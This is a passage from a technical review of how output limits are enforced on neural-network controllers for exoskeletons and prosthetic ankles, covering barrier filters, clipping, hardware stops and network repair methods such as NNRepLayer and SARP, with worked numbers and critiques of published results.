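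*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, 2021) introduced ConstraintNet, a network built so that every output falls inside the allowed region, instead of being corrected afterwards. For a convex region with flat sides, the network can assign each corner a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and output the weighted average of the corners. If the allowed interval is 6° to 10° and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the command is 9°. The network also receives a description of the region as an extra input. *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* (Brosowsky, 2023) applied the method to a car-following controller, with limits derived from a rule for avoiding rear-end collisions.

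Averaging the corners can't represent the ankle's conditional limit, because that limit is not convex. The number of corners also doubles with each joint that has its own range, reaching 64 for six joints.

### Keeping the joint in range with a barrier filter

All these methods bound the command. A control barrier function filter aims to bound the movement of the device, by changing a command when the joint's present state makes it unsafe. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive when the device is safe, and requires

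$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. This lets *h* shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its remaining size, so it never drops below zero. For an upper joint limit, *h* is the remaining distance θ_max − θ, and the condition becomes

$$\dot\theta \le \alpha(\theta_{\max}-\theta)$$

With α = 5 per second, the joint may turn at up to 100° per second when it is 20° from the limit, and at up to 10° per second when it is 2° away.

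If the controller commands the joint's speed, the filter selects the allowed speed closest to the one requested. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits. For one joint and one limit, the answer is the smaller of the requested speed and the limit. For several joints, a solver usually has to find the answer at every time step.

Neurotremor commands torque, and Aueawattthanaphisut and colleagues give this program for it, where τ_a is the torque requested:

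$$\min_\tau \|\tau-\tau_a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,\qquad h=\begin{bmatrix}\theta-\theta_{\min}\\ \theta_{\max}-\theta\end{bmatrix}$$

Written out, the two conditions are

$$\dot\theta+\alpha(\theta-\theta_{\min})\ge 0,\qquad -\dot\theta+\alpha(\theta_{\max}-\theta)\ge 0$$

Neither condition contains the torque τ. Torque changes the joint's acceleration, but not its angle or speed at that instant. Taken literally, the program therefore passes any torque if both conditions hold and has no solution if either fails. The software on the device may do something else, such as predicting the speed one step ahead, but the published equations do not include this.

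Differentiating once more brings the torque in. Let *I* be the combined inertia of the forearm and device, and let *d* be the sum of all the other torques on the joint, including gravity, friction and the wearer's muscles. Then

$$I\ddot\theta=\tau+d$$

Call the left side of the published condition ψ = ḣ + αh, and apply the barrier rule to ψ itself, with a second constant β, so that ψ̇ + βψ ≥ 0. For the upper limit this gives

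$$-\ddot\theta-(\alpha+\beta)\dot\theta+\alpha\beta(\theta_{\max}-\theta)\ge 0$$

and substituting for the acceleration gives a ceiling on the torque:

$$\tau\le I\big[\alpha\beta(\theta_{\max}-\theta)-(\alpha+\beta)\dot\theta\big]-d$$

The lower limit likewise sets a minimum command. For one joint, the quadratic program therefore just clips the command to a range that depends on the joint's angle and speed.

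Suppose the inertia is 0.1 kg·m², the limit is 120°, and both constants are 5. The elbow is at 100° and turning towards the limit at 60° per second. The published condition gives −60 + 5 × 20 = 40, which is positive, so it would allow even a torque of 10 N·m towards the limit. After ten milliseconds of that torque, the speed is about 117° per second, but the condition now allows only about 96°, and no torque can reduce the speed instantly. The corrected condition limits the acceleration to at most 25 × 20 − 10 × 60 = −100° per second squared, so with no outside torque, the motor must already be braking with at least 0.17 N·m.

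The result depends heavily on *d*. If the wearer pushes towards the limit with 2 N·m, the motor has to brake with 2.17 N·m, and a filter that assumes *d* is zero brakes far too little. If the motor's limit is 2 N·m, no permitted torque is enough. Neurotremor limits the size and change of torque before the filter, so a working filter could output a torque that exceeds those limits. Moving them into the program would avoid this, but the program might then have no solution, and the designer would again need a priority rule.

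The corrected filter keeps the joint in range if *h* and ψ both start non-negative, the sensors and the model are accurate, and the motor is strong enough. The equations are also written for continuous control, so a device that updates 100 times a second needs some margin. Twelve healthy volunteers used Neurotremor without any device-related harm, and staff never triggered the emergency stop. Aueawattthanaphisut and colleagues report that the safety limits stayed active throughout, but not how often the limits changed a torque, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the filter works.

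### Reducing assistance when something looks wrong

Other filters lower the assistance when the controller's own model is uncertain. *Neuromusculoskeletal model-informed machine learning-based control of a knee exoskeleton with uncertainties quantification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Bayesian neural network trained to predict the torque of the wearer's own knee from muscle signals and joint angles. Each weight in the network is a probability distribution instead of a single number. Drawing different weights gives different predictions, and their spread measures the uncertainty. The exoskeleton supplies 80% of the predicted torque while the uncertainty is below 0.05. The share falls to 60%, 40% and 30% as the uncertainty passes 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and to 10% at 0.2 and above.

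This rule does not cap the torque, so the device still needs a clip. If the network predicts an absurdly large torque with low uncertainty, the exoskeleton supplies 80% of it. The rule's steps also make the assistance jump. For a predicted torque of 40 N·m, the assistance drops from 24 to 16 N·m when the uncertainty rises from 0.099 to 0.101. The researchers acknowledge that the torque may not be smooth, and they did not test the method on real users.

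The uncertainty was high at the start of each movement and, in walking, around the changes between stance and swing. Assistance therefore drops just when a wearer may be relying on it, and late or missing torque caused the worst missteps in the hip exoskeleton study described earlier. The 2026 hip exoskeleton of Zhang and colleagues instead defaults to normal assistance. It reduces the torque that extends the hip when the angle between the thighs suggests that the wearer is going downhill or downstairs, but cancels the reduction if the thigh angles at heel strike fall outside a plausible range. Which default is safer depends on whether unwanted or missing torque is more likely to hurt the wearer.

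*ATP* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) addresses a different problem, sharp spikes in the torques from a learned model. A network drives the muscles of a simulated arm to follow the wearer's arm, and the simulated joint torques become the reference for an arm exoskeleton. The simulated tendons and the network's own variability cause the spikes. Before sending anything on, the software plans a sequence of torques over the next 70 ms. It keeps the torque and its rate of change inside fixed sets, and within those sets it trades off closeness to the reference, smoothness and a low "anomaly score".

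A separate model, trained on healthy people's normal use of the device, produces the score. When a wearer suddenly reversed an arm movement to imitate a collision, the score rose and the assistance fell. When the arm approached a position where the conversion between the simulated joints and the device's joints fails, the software increased the torque to steer the arm away. Only the fixed sets guarantee a bound, because the score depends on a model that may misjudge wearers unlike those in its training data.

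ATP also limits energy. Its "energy tank" is a running balance of the energy that the torque controller gives out and takes in. As the balance nears its lower limit, the software smoothly fades out the part of the controller that tracks the requested torque. Suppose the tank holds 2 joules above that limit and the controller applies 10 N·m to a joint turning at 2 radians per second. This delivers 20 watts, which would use up the 2 joules in a tenth of a second, whereas a torque limit alone would let the same torque continue indefinitely.

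When the tank is empty, the exoskeleton compensates only for its own mechanics until the wearer's movements refill the tank. Chen and colleagues leave a guaranteed minimum of assistance to future work. They tested the device on five able-bodied people. Losing assistance in an arm may be only annoying, but a prosthetic leg that faded out in the same way while bearing the wearer's weight could cause a fall.

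### Protection outside the software

All these limiters fail if the computer running them sends the wrong command, but protection in the motor driver or the mechanics still works.

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a current limit in the motor driver caps the torque whatever the controller commands. If one ampere produces 0.9 N·m at the joint, a limit of 20 amperes caps the motor's torque there at 18 N·m. This calculation depends on accurate values for the motor constant and gear ratio, and it leaves out the extra torque from the spinning motor's inertia when the joint suddenly stops.

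A slipping coupling limits the torque that passes between the motor and the joint. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Coordinative Motion-Based Bilateral Rehabilitation Training System with Exoskeleton and Haptic Devices*, fitted one to an elbow exoskeleton for patients who might train without professional supervision. A nut presses a rubber gasket between the motor shaft and the part that drives the cable. Friction makes the two turn together until the torque exceeds a threshold, and then they slip. Tightening the nut raises the threshold, so someone has to measure it and check it again as the rubber wears. If a device calculates the joint's angle from a sensor on the motor, a slip also makes every later calculation wrong, along with any limit that depends on it.

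Mechanical stops, like the shaped metal parts of the arm exoskeleton described earlier, limit the joint's angle whether the motor or the wearer is pushing. They do not limit how fast the joint reaches the stop, and a stop set for an average elbow may be too far out for a stiff one.

An emergency switch depends on someone noticing the problem. If an operator takes 300 ms to react, a controller that sends 100 commands a second will send 30 more in that time. Having an operator watch is practical in a treadmill trial like the one in *SMAT*, but not at home. Cutting the power can also be unsafe. An unpowered hip exoskeleton adds weight and some resistance, but a powered knee that goes limp under load can drop its wearer, so its designers have to decide what the joint does when it loses power.

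### Why the network may not need a proof

If the last operation before the motor driver clips the command to between −14° and 24°, the command stays in that range whatever number the network outputs. Engineers can therefore establish the range without proving anything about the network's weights, and it still holds if they retrain or replace the network. They can check the clip by reading a few lines of code, which is far easier than checking a network with thousands of weights.

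To guarantee the bound, the clip must come last. The hip exoskeleton of Zhang and colleagues also passes its torque command through a second-order Butterworth filter, which smooths out changes faster than about 5 Hz. When its input jumps, this type of filter overshoots by about 4% of the jump. If the filter came after the 22 N·m clip, a jump from −22 to 22 N·m would briefly produce a command of almost 24 N·m.

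The network's software must also be unable to stop or overwrite the limiter, which is easiest to ensure if the limiter runs on its own processor. ATP has two computers, but the PC that runs the network's simulation also refines the torque, so one crash could stop both the simulation and the refinement.

Simple limiters are also more independent because they need less information:

| Limiter | What has to be right |
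|---|---|
| Fixed range | The stored limits |
| Limit on change | The stored limit, the last command and the time step |
| Conditional limit | The stored limits and the reading of the body's position |
| Barrier filter | The joint's angle and speed, its inertia, and the outside torques |
| Uncertainty-based reduction | Another learned estimate |

A slipped strap can give the network a false thigh angle. This error does not affect a fixed range, but a conditional limit based on thigh angle uses the same false value, so the network and its safeguard can fail together. The argument also covers only the limits that the limiter enforces, and a command within those limits can still be harmful. For example, a prosthetic hand may open because its wearer tries to grip harder.

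### What limiting costs

Limiting how much the command can change per step delays fast movements. Bari and colleagues measured a push-off speed of about 325° per second in normal walking. At that speed, a 20° movement takes 62 ms. A limit of 2° per step at 100 commands a second lengthens it to 100 ms, so the foot finishes pushing off 38 ms late.

Smoothing also adds delay, about 45 ms for slow signals with the 5 Hz filter, but delay isn't always harmful. Torque and power from Zhang and colleagues' exoskeleton peaked 50 to 100 ms after those of the wearer's own hip. The researchers regard such delays as useful because the torque then peaks when the joint is moving fastest and delivers more power.

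Limiters can also make the torque change abruptly. Clipping makes a smoothly rising command go flat, and rules with thresholds, like the one based on uncertainty, make the command jump. A gradual transition like ATP's fading energy tank avoids the jump, but it starts reducing assistance before the limit requires it.

A less obvious problem is that the limiter creates situations that were absent from the network's training data. A network that takes its last ten commands as inputs, as the ankle network does, should receive the commands that the limiter sent. If the software records 31° when the motor received 10°, the network computes its next output from an incorrect history. Even with the correct record, the training data may not include a history in which the command lagged so far behind the movement the network was fitted to.

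Scaling has a similar effect. *SMAT*'s network receives its own recent outputs as normalised values. A value of 0.8 meant 20 N·m in training, but only 8 N·m in the trials with the 10 N·m limit. The assistance was still well timed for all five wearers, so this network worked despite the change.

Drewing, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Empirical and Reinforcement Learning (RL)-Based Control*, had less success. They used reinforcement learning to find a pattern of assistance for a soft thigh exosuit, ignored the hardware's limits during training, and then scaled the pattern down to fit. In four healthy people, it did no better than a hand-designed pattern and increased the activity of some muscles at the front of the thigh. They concluded that scaling did not seem to be enough. However, when they repeated the simulation with the torque limit in place, it produced a pattern similar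 to the scaled one. Differences between the simulated body and real people may therefore explain more of the failure than the missing limit.

Min and Azizan give the clearest numbers on training with the limits in place. They simulated a vehicle steering around two obstacles and scored each controller by a cost that rises with the vehicle's distance from its target and with the control effort:

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation, added up along the path |
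|---|---|---|
| Network without limits | 422 | 158 |
| Network with a penalty for violations | 480 | 6.9 |
| Conventional controller with a barrier filter | 948 | 0 |
| Network trained with the HardNet layer | 519 | 0 |

The penalty removed most of the violation. HardNet removed all of it, but its cost was 23% higher than the unrestricted network's. The barrier filter was as safe as HardNet, but its cost was much higher than HardNet's. Part of that difference comes from the conventional controller the filter was correcting, which was designed without accounting for the obstacles. The experiment did not test the filter on the unrestricted network, so it doesn't show how much performance a developer loses by adding a limiter only after training.

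## Repairing a trained network so that it obeys the limits

There is little reason to change a network's weights just to keep its commands within a fixed range, such as −14° to 24°, because one line of code can clip them to that range. Suppose the recorded movement was 31° and the network also outputs 31°. Clipping sends 24°, the allowed command with the smallest error, so no repaired network can do better on that input. Clipping also leaves every command that was already in range unchanged.

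Repair means changing a trained network so that its outputs meet stated limits while its other behaviour changes little. It is more useful when the limit is harder to enforce afterwards. A limiter that enforces the ankle's conditional limit makes the command jump from 1° to 3°, or leaves it stuck at the edge. Some limits apply to a quantity that the network doesn't output, such as the pressure under the heel, so there is no number to clip. A developer can also repair the network and still clip its output. A network that mostly obeys the limits rarely triggers the limiter, so fewer command histories arise that the training data never contained.

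The main test of repair on a medical device is the powered-ankle study by Majd and colleagues. They compared their method with other ways of changing the network but not with simply clipping its output, so their results don't show how much better repair is than clipping.

### More training on corrected examples

The simplest repair is more training. An engineer runs the network on recorded sensor readings, collects the readings for which its output breaks the limit, and corrects the output for each. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on these corrected examples. Majd and colleagues made very small adjustments and changed the output layer before the others, so that fitting the corrected examples would not make the network worse on other inputs. Retraining starts from scratch on the whole training set, with the corrected outputs in place of the faulty ones.

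Neither method guarantees the limit, even on the corrected examples. Training lowers an average squared error, and a small error can fall on the wrong side of a limit. If the corrected answer is 24° and the network comes within 0.3° of it, the output may be 24.3°. The engineer can set the corrected answer to 23° to leave a margin, or keep training until every corrected example passes, as Majd and colleagues did. But training may never reach that point, and success on those examples does not bound the output for other readings.

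The conditional limit also makes the correction ambiguous. If the limit forbids everything between 1° and 3° and the network outputs 2°, either end is an acceptable correction, and someone has to pick one. If two nearly identical readings are assigned 1° and 3°, the single output that minimizes squared error across both is 2°, which the limit forbids.

Retraining can still work well. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) tested it on a network that controls a simulated insulin pump, a hard case because a pump cannot remove excess insulin and can only switch off. The paper reports that the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained one in none. If those runs were a random sample, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. It also holds only for patients who respond to insulin as the model does.

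A newer variant, described in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025), moves each training update to the nearest weights that it estimates will keep the network within the limits. The network must already obey the limits at the start, so the method preserves safety during later training but can't make an unsafe network safe. The estimate also depends on how sensitive the limits are to changes in the weights, which is difficult to calculate for a neural network.

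### Repair as an optimisation problem

NNRepLayer, the method of Majd and colleagues, makes the limits conditions that any solution must satisfy. The engineer first picks a set of samples, each a set of sensor readings with the recorded ankle angle, and includes some on which the network breaks the limit. The engineer then picks one layer of the network and freezes all the others. A solver looks for new weights *W* and constants *b* for that layer:

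$$\min_{W,\,b,\,\delta}\ \sum_{n}(y_n-t_n)^2+\delta$$

subject to

$$y_n \text{ meets the limit},\qquad |W-W_0|\le\delta,\qquad |b-b_0|\le\delta$$

Here *y* is the repaired network's output on sample *n*, and *t* is the recorded angle. *W*₀ and *b*₀ are the weights and constants before repair, and δ is the largest change to any single weight or constant. The sum keeps the network's output close to the recorded movement, and the δ term discourages large changes to the weights and constants. Majd and colleagues include both because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour, so staying near the old weights is not enough to preserve the gait.

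Freezing the other layers keeps the problem manageable, because the inputs to the chosen layer are then fixed numbers for each sample, and the layer's sums are linear in the unknown weights. If two layers changed at once, the output would contain products of unknown weights, and the solver could no longer handle the problem in this form.

The ReLUs still need special handling, because max(0, *s*) has a crease at zero. NNRepLayer gives each ReLU on each sample a binary variable φ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let *s* be the unit's sum, *r* its output, and *L* and *U* numbers that *s* cannot go below or above, with *L* negative and *U* positive. Four linear conditions then reproduce the ReLU exactly:

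$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge s,\qquad r\le s-L(1-\varphi),\qquad r\le U\varphi$$

If *L* = −5, *U* = 8 and *s* = 3, then φ must be 1, because φ = 0 would force *r* to 0 under the last condition, while the second requires *r* to be at least 3. With φ = 1, the third condition gives *r* ≤ 3, so *r* is exactly 3. If *s* is −2 instead, the same reasoning gives φ = 0 and *r* = 0. The closer *L* and *U* are to the true extremes, the faster the solver can rule out wrong settings of φ. Majd and colleagues calculate *L* and *U* by interval arithmetic, which the next section explains.

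The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which has a squared error to minimise, linear conditions to meet, and some variables that can only be 0 or 1. A solver splits the problem into branches by setting binary variables to 0 or 1, and discards a branch when it can show that the branch contains nothing better than the best solution so far. Repairing the third hidden layer of the ankle network means finding 1,056 weights and constants. With 32 units and 150 samples, the program has up to 4,800 binary variables, and a conditional limit adds more to represent its "or".

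### What the theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that if the new weights satisfy all the conditions of the program, the repaired network meets the limit on every sample to which the program applied that limit. This follows directly, since meeting the limit on those samples is one of the conditions. The weights don't have to be the best possible, so an engineer can stop the solver early without losing the guarantee, once it has found weights that satisfy the conditions. The result assumes that the solver makes no numerical errors.

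The theorem does not cover any other input. The toy network from the first section computes 0.5 max(0, *x*) + 1.5 max(0, *x* − 10), where *x* is the shin angle, and it breaks a limit of 24° whenever *x* is above 19.5°. Suppose an engineer repairs its two output weights using the recorded answers at 5° and 15°, and imposes the limit at a single faulty reading of 30°. If δ is left out and there is no recorded answer at 30°, the best new weights are about 0.98 and −0.28.

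| Shin angle | Original output | Repaired output | Clipped output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.5° | 4.9° | 2.5° |
| 15° | 15° | 13.4° | 15° |
| 30° | 45° | 24° | 24° |
| 60° | 105° | 45.2° | 24° |

The repair meets the limit at 30°, as the theorem guarantees, and more than halves the output at 60°, which remains far too large. It also makes the network less accurate at 5° and 15°, where it needed no repair. Adding 60° to the repair samples would bring the output there down to 24° as well, but the error at 5° would grow from 2.4° to 3.4°. A network with thousands of weights has far more freedom to meet the limit and stay accurate, though the guarantee has the same form.

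Majd and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing samples that represent the inputs the device will receive. A companion paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2022), puts the repair in a loop with a verifier, a program that searches for remaining violations and returns them as new samples.

### The ankle experiment

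The ankle network was trained on data from one able-bodied person's walking. Majd and colleagues repaired it with 150 samples from that data, some faulty and some not, then tested it on 2,000 samples that the repair had not used. At 100 readings a second, the repair samples amount to 1.5 seconds of data and the test samples to 20 seconds.

Two measures describe the outcome of a repair. Repair efficacy is the percentage of faulty samples that meet the limit after the repair. Introduced bugs is the percentage of test samples that met the limit before the repair but break it afterwards. A repair needs to do well on both, because it could fix every known fault and still create others.

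The comparison includes fine-tuning, retraining and REASSURE, a method from another group that leaves the original weights alone and adds small patch networks. Each patch corrects the output on one flat piece of the network's graph, the piece containing a faulty sample. REASSURE's guarantee covers that whole piece, which is more than the single points covered by NNRepLayer's theorem. These are averages over 50 runs:

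| Limit | Method | Repair efficacy | Introduced bugs | Average change in output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | NNRepLayer | 99% | 0.09% | 1.4° | 233 s |
| | Retraining | 98% | 0.65% | 1.4° | 127 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 97% | 0.95% | 1.2° | 25 s |
| | REASSURE | 97% | 0% | 2.3° | 14 s |
| Limit on change | NNRepLayer | 98% | 0.19% | 0.5° | 112 s |
| | Retraining | 98% | 0.28% | 0.5° | 101 s |
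| | Fine-tuning | 88% | 2.47% | 0.6° | 8 s |
| | REASSURE | 19% | 85% | 0.6° | 30 s |
| Conditional | NNRepLayer | 93% | 0.11% | 0.35° | 480 s |
| | Retraining | 76% | 0.12% | 0.31° | 180 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 72% | 0.27% | 0.7° | 18 s |
| | REASSURE | No solution | No solution | No solution | No solution |

Plain retraining does almost as well as NNRepLayer on the fixed range and the limit on change, where the differences in efficacy are smaller than the variation between runs. NNRepLayer is clearly better on the conditional limit, where it fixes 93% of the faults and retraining fixes 76%. This fits the problem with corrected answers described above, since the solver can choose a side of the forbidden interval for each sample, so nobody has to choose in advance.

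REASSURE's poor results on the ankle may not carry over to other problems. Majd and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, after checking their setup with its developers, and found that the patches produced large commands in the repaired areas. They also doubt that the method suits networks with many inputs, because it has to divide the input space into flat pieces. It did better on a much smaller problem, a cruise-control network, in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026). There it changed only about 1% of the controller's behaviour, compared with 48% for fine-tuning, but the verifier they used could not handle the patched network and so could not confirm that it was safe.

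The same person then walked for ten minutes on the prosthetic ankle, using a carbon-fibre "bypass" that lets an able-bodied person wear a prosthesis. Majd and colleagues tested the repairs for the fixed range and the limit on change, and report that the commands stayed within both limits, even for readings far from any repair sample. This is encouraging because strides on the bypass were unlike those in the training data. They tested the conditional limit only in simulation.

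### Why the conditional limit is hard for any network

The 93% figure may partly reflect a mathematical obstacle. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump as its inputs change smoothly. When the thigh is between −2° and −0.5° and every other sensor reading is in its normal range, any combination of readings can change smoothly into any other without leaving those ranges. If the network outputs 0° for one combination and 4° for another, it must output the forbidden value of 2° for some combination in between.

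A continuous network can therefore obey the conditional limit throughout that set only by staying on one side of the gap, always at or below 1° or always at or above 3°. The thigh passes through −1° twice in a stride, backwards while the foot is on the ground and forwards during the swing, and the ankle may need to be on a different side of the gap each time. If so, the network can obey the limit throughout walking only if the readings in between never occur.

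A limiter can satisfy the conditional limit everywhere because its output can jump, but the jump is itself a problem. Majd and colleagues rejected another published repair method partly because it makes the network discontinuous, and they consider a discontinuous network unusable for control. Making this limit hold for every possible reading requires either accepting a jump or confining the ankle to one side of the gap.

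### Choosing the layer, and the cost of larger networks

Repairing only the output layer is much faster, because no ReLU comes after it and only 33 numbers have to be found for the ankle network. Such a repair always exists for a fixed range, because setting the weights to zero and the constant to 5° satisfies the limit on every sample. However, a network repaired that way would be useless for walking.

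For the limit on change, Majd and colleagues found that no output-layer repair satisfied all the conditions. A constant output fails because the limit depends on the previous command, which varies throughout the stride. The 32 signals entering the output layer are fixed, and apparently no combination of them stayed close enough to the previous command on every sample.

They also report no solution for the conditional limit, which is harder to explain. A network that always outputs 0° obeys this limit, so the program as published should have a solution. The most likely reason is that they also capped how far each weight could move. The published program has no such cap, but the calculation of *L* and *U* assumes one. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the method, also reports that output-layer repair sometimes had no solution,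 while hidden-layer repair always had one in its experiments.

Repairing a hidden layer gives the solver more freedom but takes longer. Majd and colleagues repaired a network with 256 units in each hidden layer, using 1,000 samples. If they repaired the last hidden layer, the problem had up to 256,000 binary variables. They stopped the solver after 10 hours and kept the best solution it had found, which fixed all the faulty samples and changed the output by 0.62° on average. It might not have been the best possible repair, but the theorem still applied to it.

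A ten-hour repair is acceptable if it is done once in a laboratory, but it is a bigger obstacle if a clinic changes a patient's limits at each fitting. Every change needs a new repair, whereas changing a clip means editing two numbers. Repairing only some of the units may help. In a network with 64 units per layer, changing 10 units took 30 minutes instead of 6 hours, and the result was about 7% worse by the program's own measure. Other choices of 10 units gave no solution, and Majd and colleagues seem to have found the good set by first solving the full repair, which would cancel the time saved.

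The same group has also tried adding units instead of changing weights. In *Enhancing Neural Networks for Safety in Robot Learning*, Majd, Fainekos and Ben Amor train new units to respond to the faulty samples, then adjust the output layer so that the network's outputs for those samples meet the limit. The new units should stay inactive for other inputs, leaving the original gait unchanged. Majd says the idea was inspired by cascade-correlation, an older algorithm for growing a network. The group demonstrated the method on a model of the prosthesis.

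### What the remaining faults mean for a wearer

Efficacy is measured only on the samples that were faulty before the repair, so 99% efficacy does not mean that the device is safe 99% of the time. Suppose the original network breaks the fixed range on 5% of its commands, which at 100 commands a second is five violations a second. A repair with 99% efficacy leaves one every 20 seconds. Introduced bugs at a rate of 0.09% add about one every 11 seconds, so in this example the repair creates more violations than it leaves behind. For the conditional limit, 93% efficacy leaves about one violation every 3 seconds, given the same starting rate. In practice the violations would come in bursts, because successive readings are so similar.

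How much this matters depends on the size of each violation. Majd and colleagues measured how far each output exceeded the limit and found that the distance stayed close to zero after the repair, even for unfamiliar inputs. If the desired angle is 0.2° too high, the PD loop from the earlier example adds 0.8 N·m for a hundredth of a second, which a wearer is unlikely to notice. A single command of 60° could throw the wearer off balance, but it would count the same in the efficacy figure.

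How much a partial repair helps also depends on the injury that the limit is meant to prevent. The conditional limit protects a joint from wear over many years, so cutting the time spent in a bad posture by 93% could provide most of the benefit. If a limit is meant to prevent a fall, a single violation may be enough to cause one. Clipping the network's output or limiting how much it can change removes the leftover violations of those two limits, and after a good repair this step would rarely need to alter the output.

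The test samples came from the same person's ordinary walking, so the percentages don't apply to stumbles, slipped straps or other people. A learned controller is most likely to make a large error in these cases, and a repair has no guaranteed effect on them unless the engineer included such readings in the samples used for the repair.

### Limiting the pressure under the heel

NNRepLayer can limit only the network's outputs, but the wearer may be hurt by something that an output causes. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) extended repair to these effects with a method called SARP, described in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*. They wanted to keep the pressure under the heel of the prosthetic foot below 50 newtons per square centimetre, roughly the weight of 5 kg on each square centimetre. They do not explain why they chose 50. No fixed range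 of ankle angles corresponds to this limit, because the same angle can produce high pressure at heel strike and none during swing.

SARP uses two networks. The controller reads the last ten sets of sensor readings and outputs the next 30 ankle angles, but the PD loop uses only the first. The predictor uses the readings and the planned angles to estimate what the sensors will measure next, including the pressure at four points on the heel. Both networks learned from recordings of an able-bodied person walking without the prosthesis. During the repair, the predictor's weights stay fixed while the controller's weights change until the predicted pressures are low enough.

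A mixed-integer program would be impractical here, since the networks have 512 units per hidden layer and SARP changes all the controller's layers at once. It uses ordinary gradient-based training with an extra cost for breaking the limit. Let *g* be the amount by which a predicted pressure exceeds 50, or zero if it doesn't. The training minimises

$$\|\pi-\pi_{0}\|^2+\lambda g+\frac{\mu}{2}g^2$$

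where the first term measures how far the repaired controller's angles are from the original's. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which is itself negative there.) After each round of training, SARP raises λ in proportion to the remaining violation and multiplies μ by a constant. It stops when every sample in the training data meets the limit. This approach is known as an augmented Lagrangian.

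An example with a single pressure shows why the penalty has to keep growing. The limit is 50, the pressure would be 60 without it, and the first term of the objective is the squared distance from 60. With λ = 0 and μ = 5, the starting values in the ankle experiment, the objective is lowest at a pressure of 52.9. Multiplying μ by 5, as the experiment did, lowers this pressure to 50.7, and doing so again lowers it to 50.2. A squared penalty alone never brings the pressure down to 50, because it adds almost nothing for a tiny violation. The λ term still adds a meaningful penalty when the violation is tiny, so it can close the gap.

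SARP therefore offers a weaker guarantee than NNRepLayer in one respect, because its training may never meet the limit on every sample. If the training does stop, the predicted pressure meets the limit on those samples.

On test data, SARP fixed 99% of the violations when the controller received heel-pressure readings and 100% when it did not. A separate repair, which limited the change in ankle angle, fixed 99% of the violations of that limit. When the same person walked on the prosthesis, heel pressures stayed below 50 with both pressure-limited controllers. The version without pressure readings is more practical, because pressure sensors add cost and complexity to a prosthesis. However, on samples that were already safe, repair increased its error in ankle angle by 30%, compared with 2% for the version with the readings.

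With full sensor readings, the repair changed the pressures by 425% on average, which Majd and colleagues attribute to keeping them below the threshold. By their formula, however, lowering a pressure can change it by at most −100%, so an average of 425% would mean that some pressures rose several-fold. These pressures may have been tiny and stayed harmless, but the figure does not measure how well the limit worked.

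### When the guarantee rests on a prediction

A limit on heel pressure protects the wearer more directly than a limit on the ankle angle, but it is harder to guarantee because the pressure has to be predicted. If the predictor can be wrong by 4 N/cm², the real pressure may be 53 when the prediction is 49. An engineer could hold the prediction below 46 to keep the real pressure below 50, but the size of the error is known only for conditions like those in the data.

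The repair can make the predictor less reliable. It changes the ankle angles, so the predictor may be applied to movements that the original recordings don't contain. Training also favors any change in the controller that lowers the predicted pressure, including changes that do so only because the predictor is wrong. The walking trial is some evidence against serious errors of this kind, but it covered only one person on one device.

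Even with a perfect predictor, the pressure under the foot could still get too high. SARP limited four heel sensors out of the sixteen under the foot, so a controller could satisfy the limit by shifting the load towards the toes. The ankle motor also doesn't fully control the pressure, so if the wearer steps off a kerb and lands hard on the heel, there may be no ankle angle that keeps the pressure below 50.

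Majd and colleagues measured the effect of a poor predictor in a different task, driving a simulated robot through a hospital. The original controller reached its destination in 69% of runs, and 74% of its samples were safe, meaning that the robot was at least 0.3 metres from any obstacle. After SARP's repair, both figures were about 98%. When the collision predictor was less than 96% accurate, the robot reached its destination in fewer than 90% of runs, but more than 94% of samples remained safe. The poor predictor mostly made the robot reach its destination less often, whereas one that systematically underestimates heel pressure could allow the pressure to exceed its limit while the gait stays intact.

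On the hospital task, two reinforcement learning methods designed for safety reached the destination in only 72 to 78% of runs when given the same three hours of simulated driving as SARP. With 18 to 30 hours, they reached it in 90 to 97% of runs, and only 0.1 to 0.6% of their samples were unsafe, compared with 2.2% of SARP's. SARP needed far less training, which matters when training means a person walking on an unsafe leg, but the longer training produced a safer robot.

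### Newer repair methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses two weaknesses of the ankle methods. One is that a repair can damage behaviour that was already correct. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) starts with a controller that a verifier has proved safe from some starting positions, and requires the repaired controller to remain provably safe from them. Its method, ISAR, makes small random changes to the weights and rejects any change that causes a failure in simulated runs from those positions. At the end, it runs the verifier again.

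Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on a simulated underwater vehicle and on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. ISAR repaired 81% of the faulty groups of starting positions for the vehicle and about 24% for the car, without losing any of the proofs. They also ran an output-layer repair based on the earlier work of Majd's group, which lost none of the proofs for the vehicle but about 90% of them for the car. That test put the method at a disadvantage, since it had only 220 training points, taken from two successful runs. It still shows that the low rate of introduced bugs on the ankle does not guarantee a low rate on other controllers.

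The other weakness is that NNRepLayer corrects a command only at the moment it breaks the limit. That is enough for a limit on the command itself, but may be too late for a limit on movement. The elbow exoskeleton in the previous section, for example, had to start braking well before the joint reached its end stop. ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, traces a predicted violation back to the last step at which a different action would still have prevented it, and changes the action there. If it finishes successfully, the repaired controller is provably safe for the modelled system, either for a set number of steps or indefinitely.

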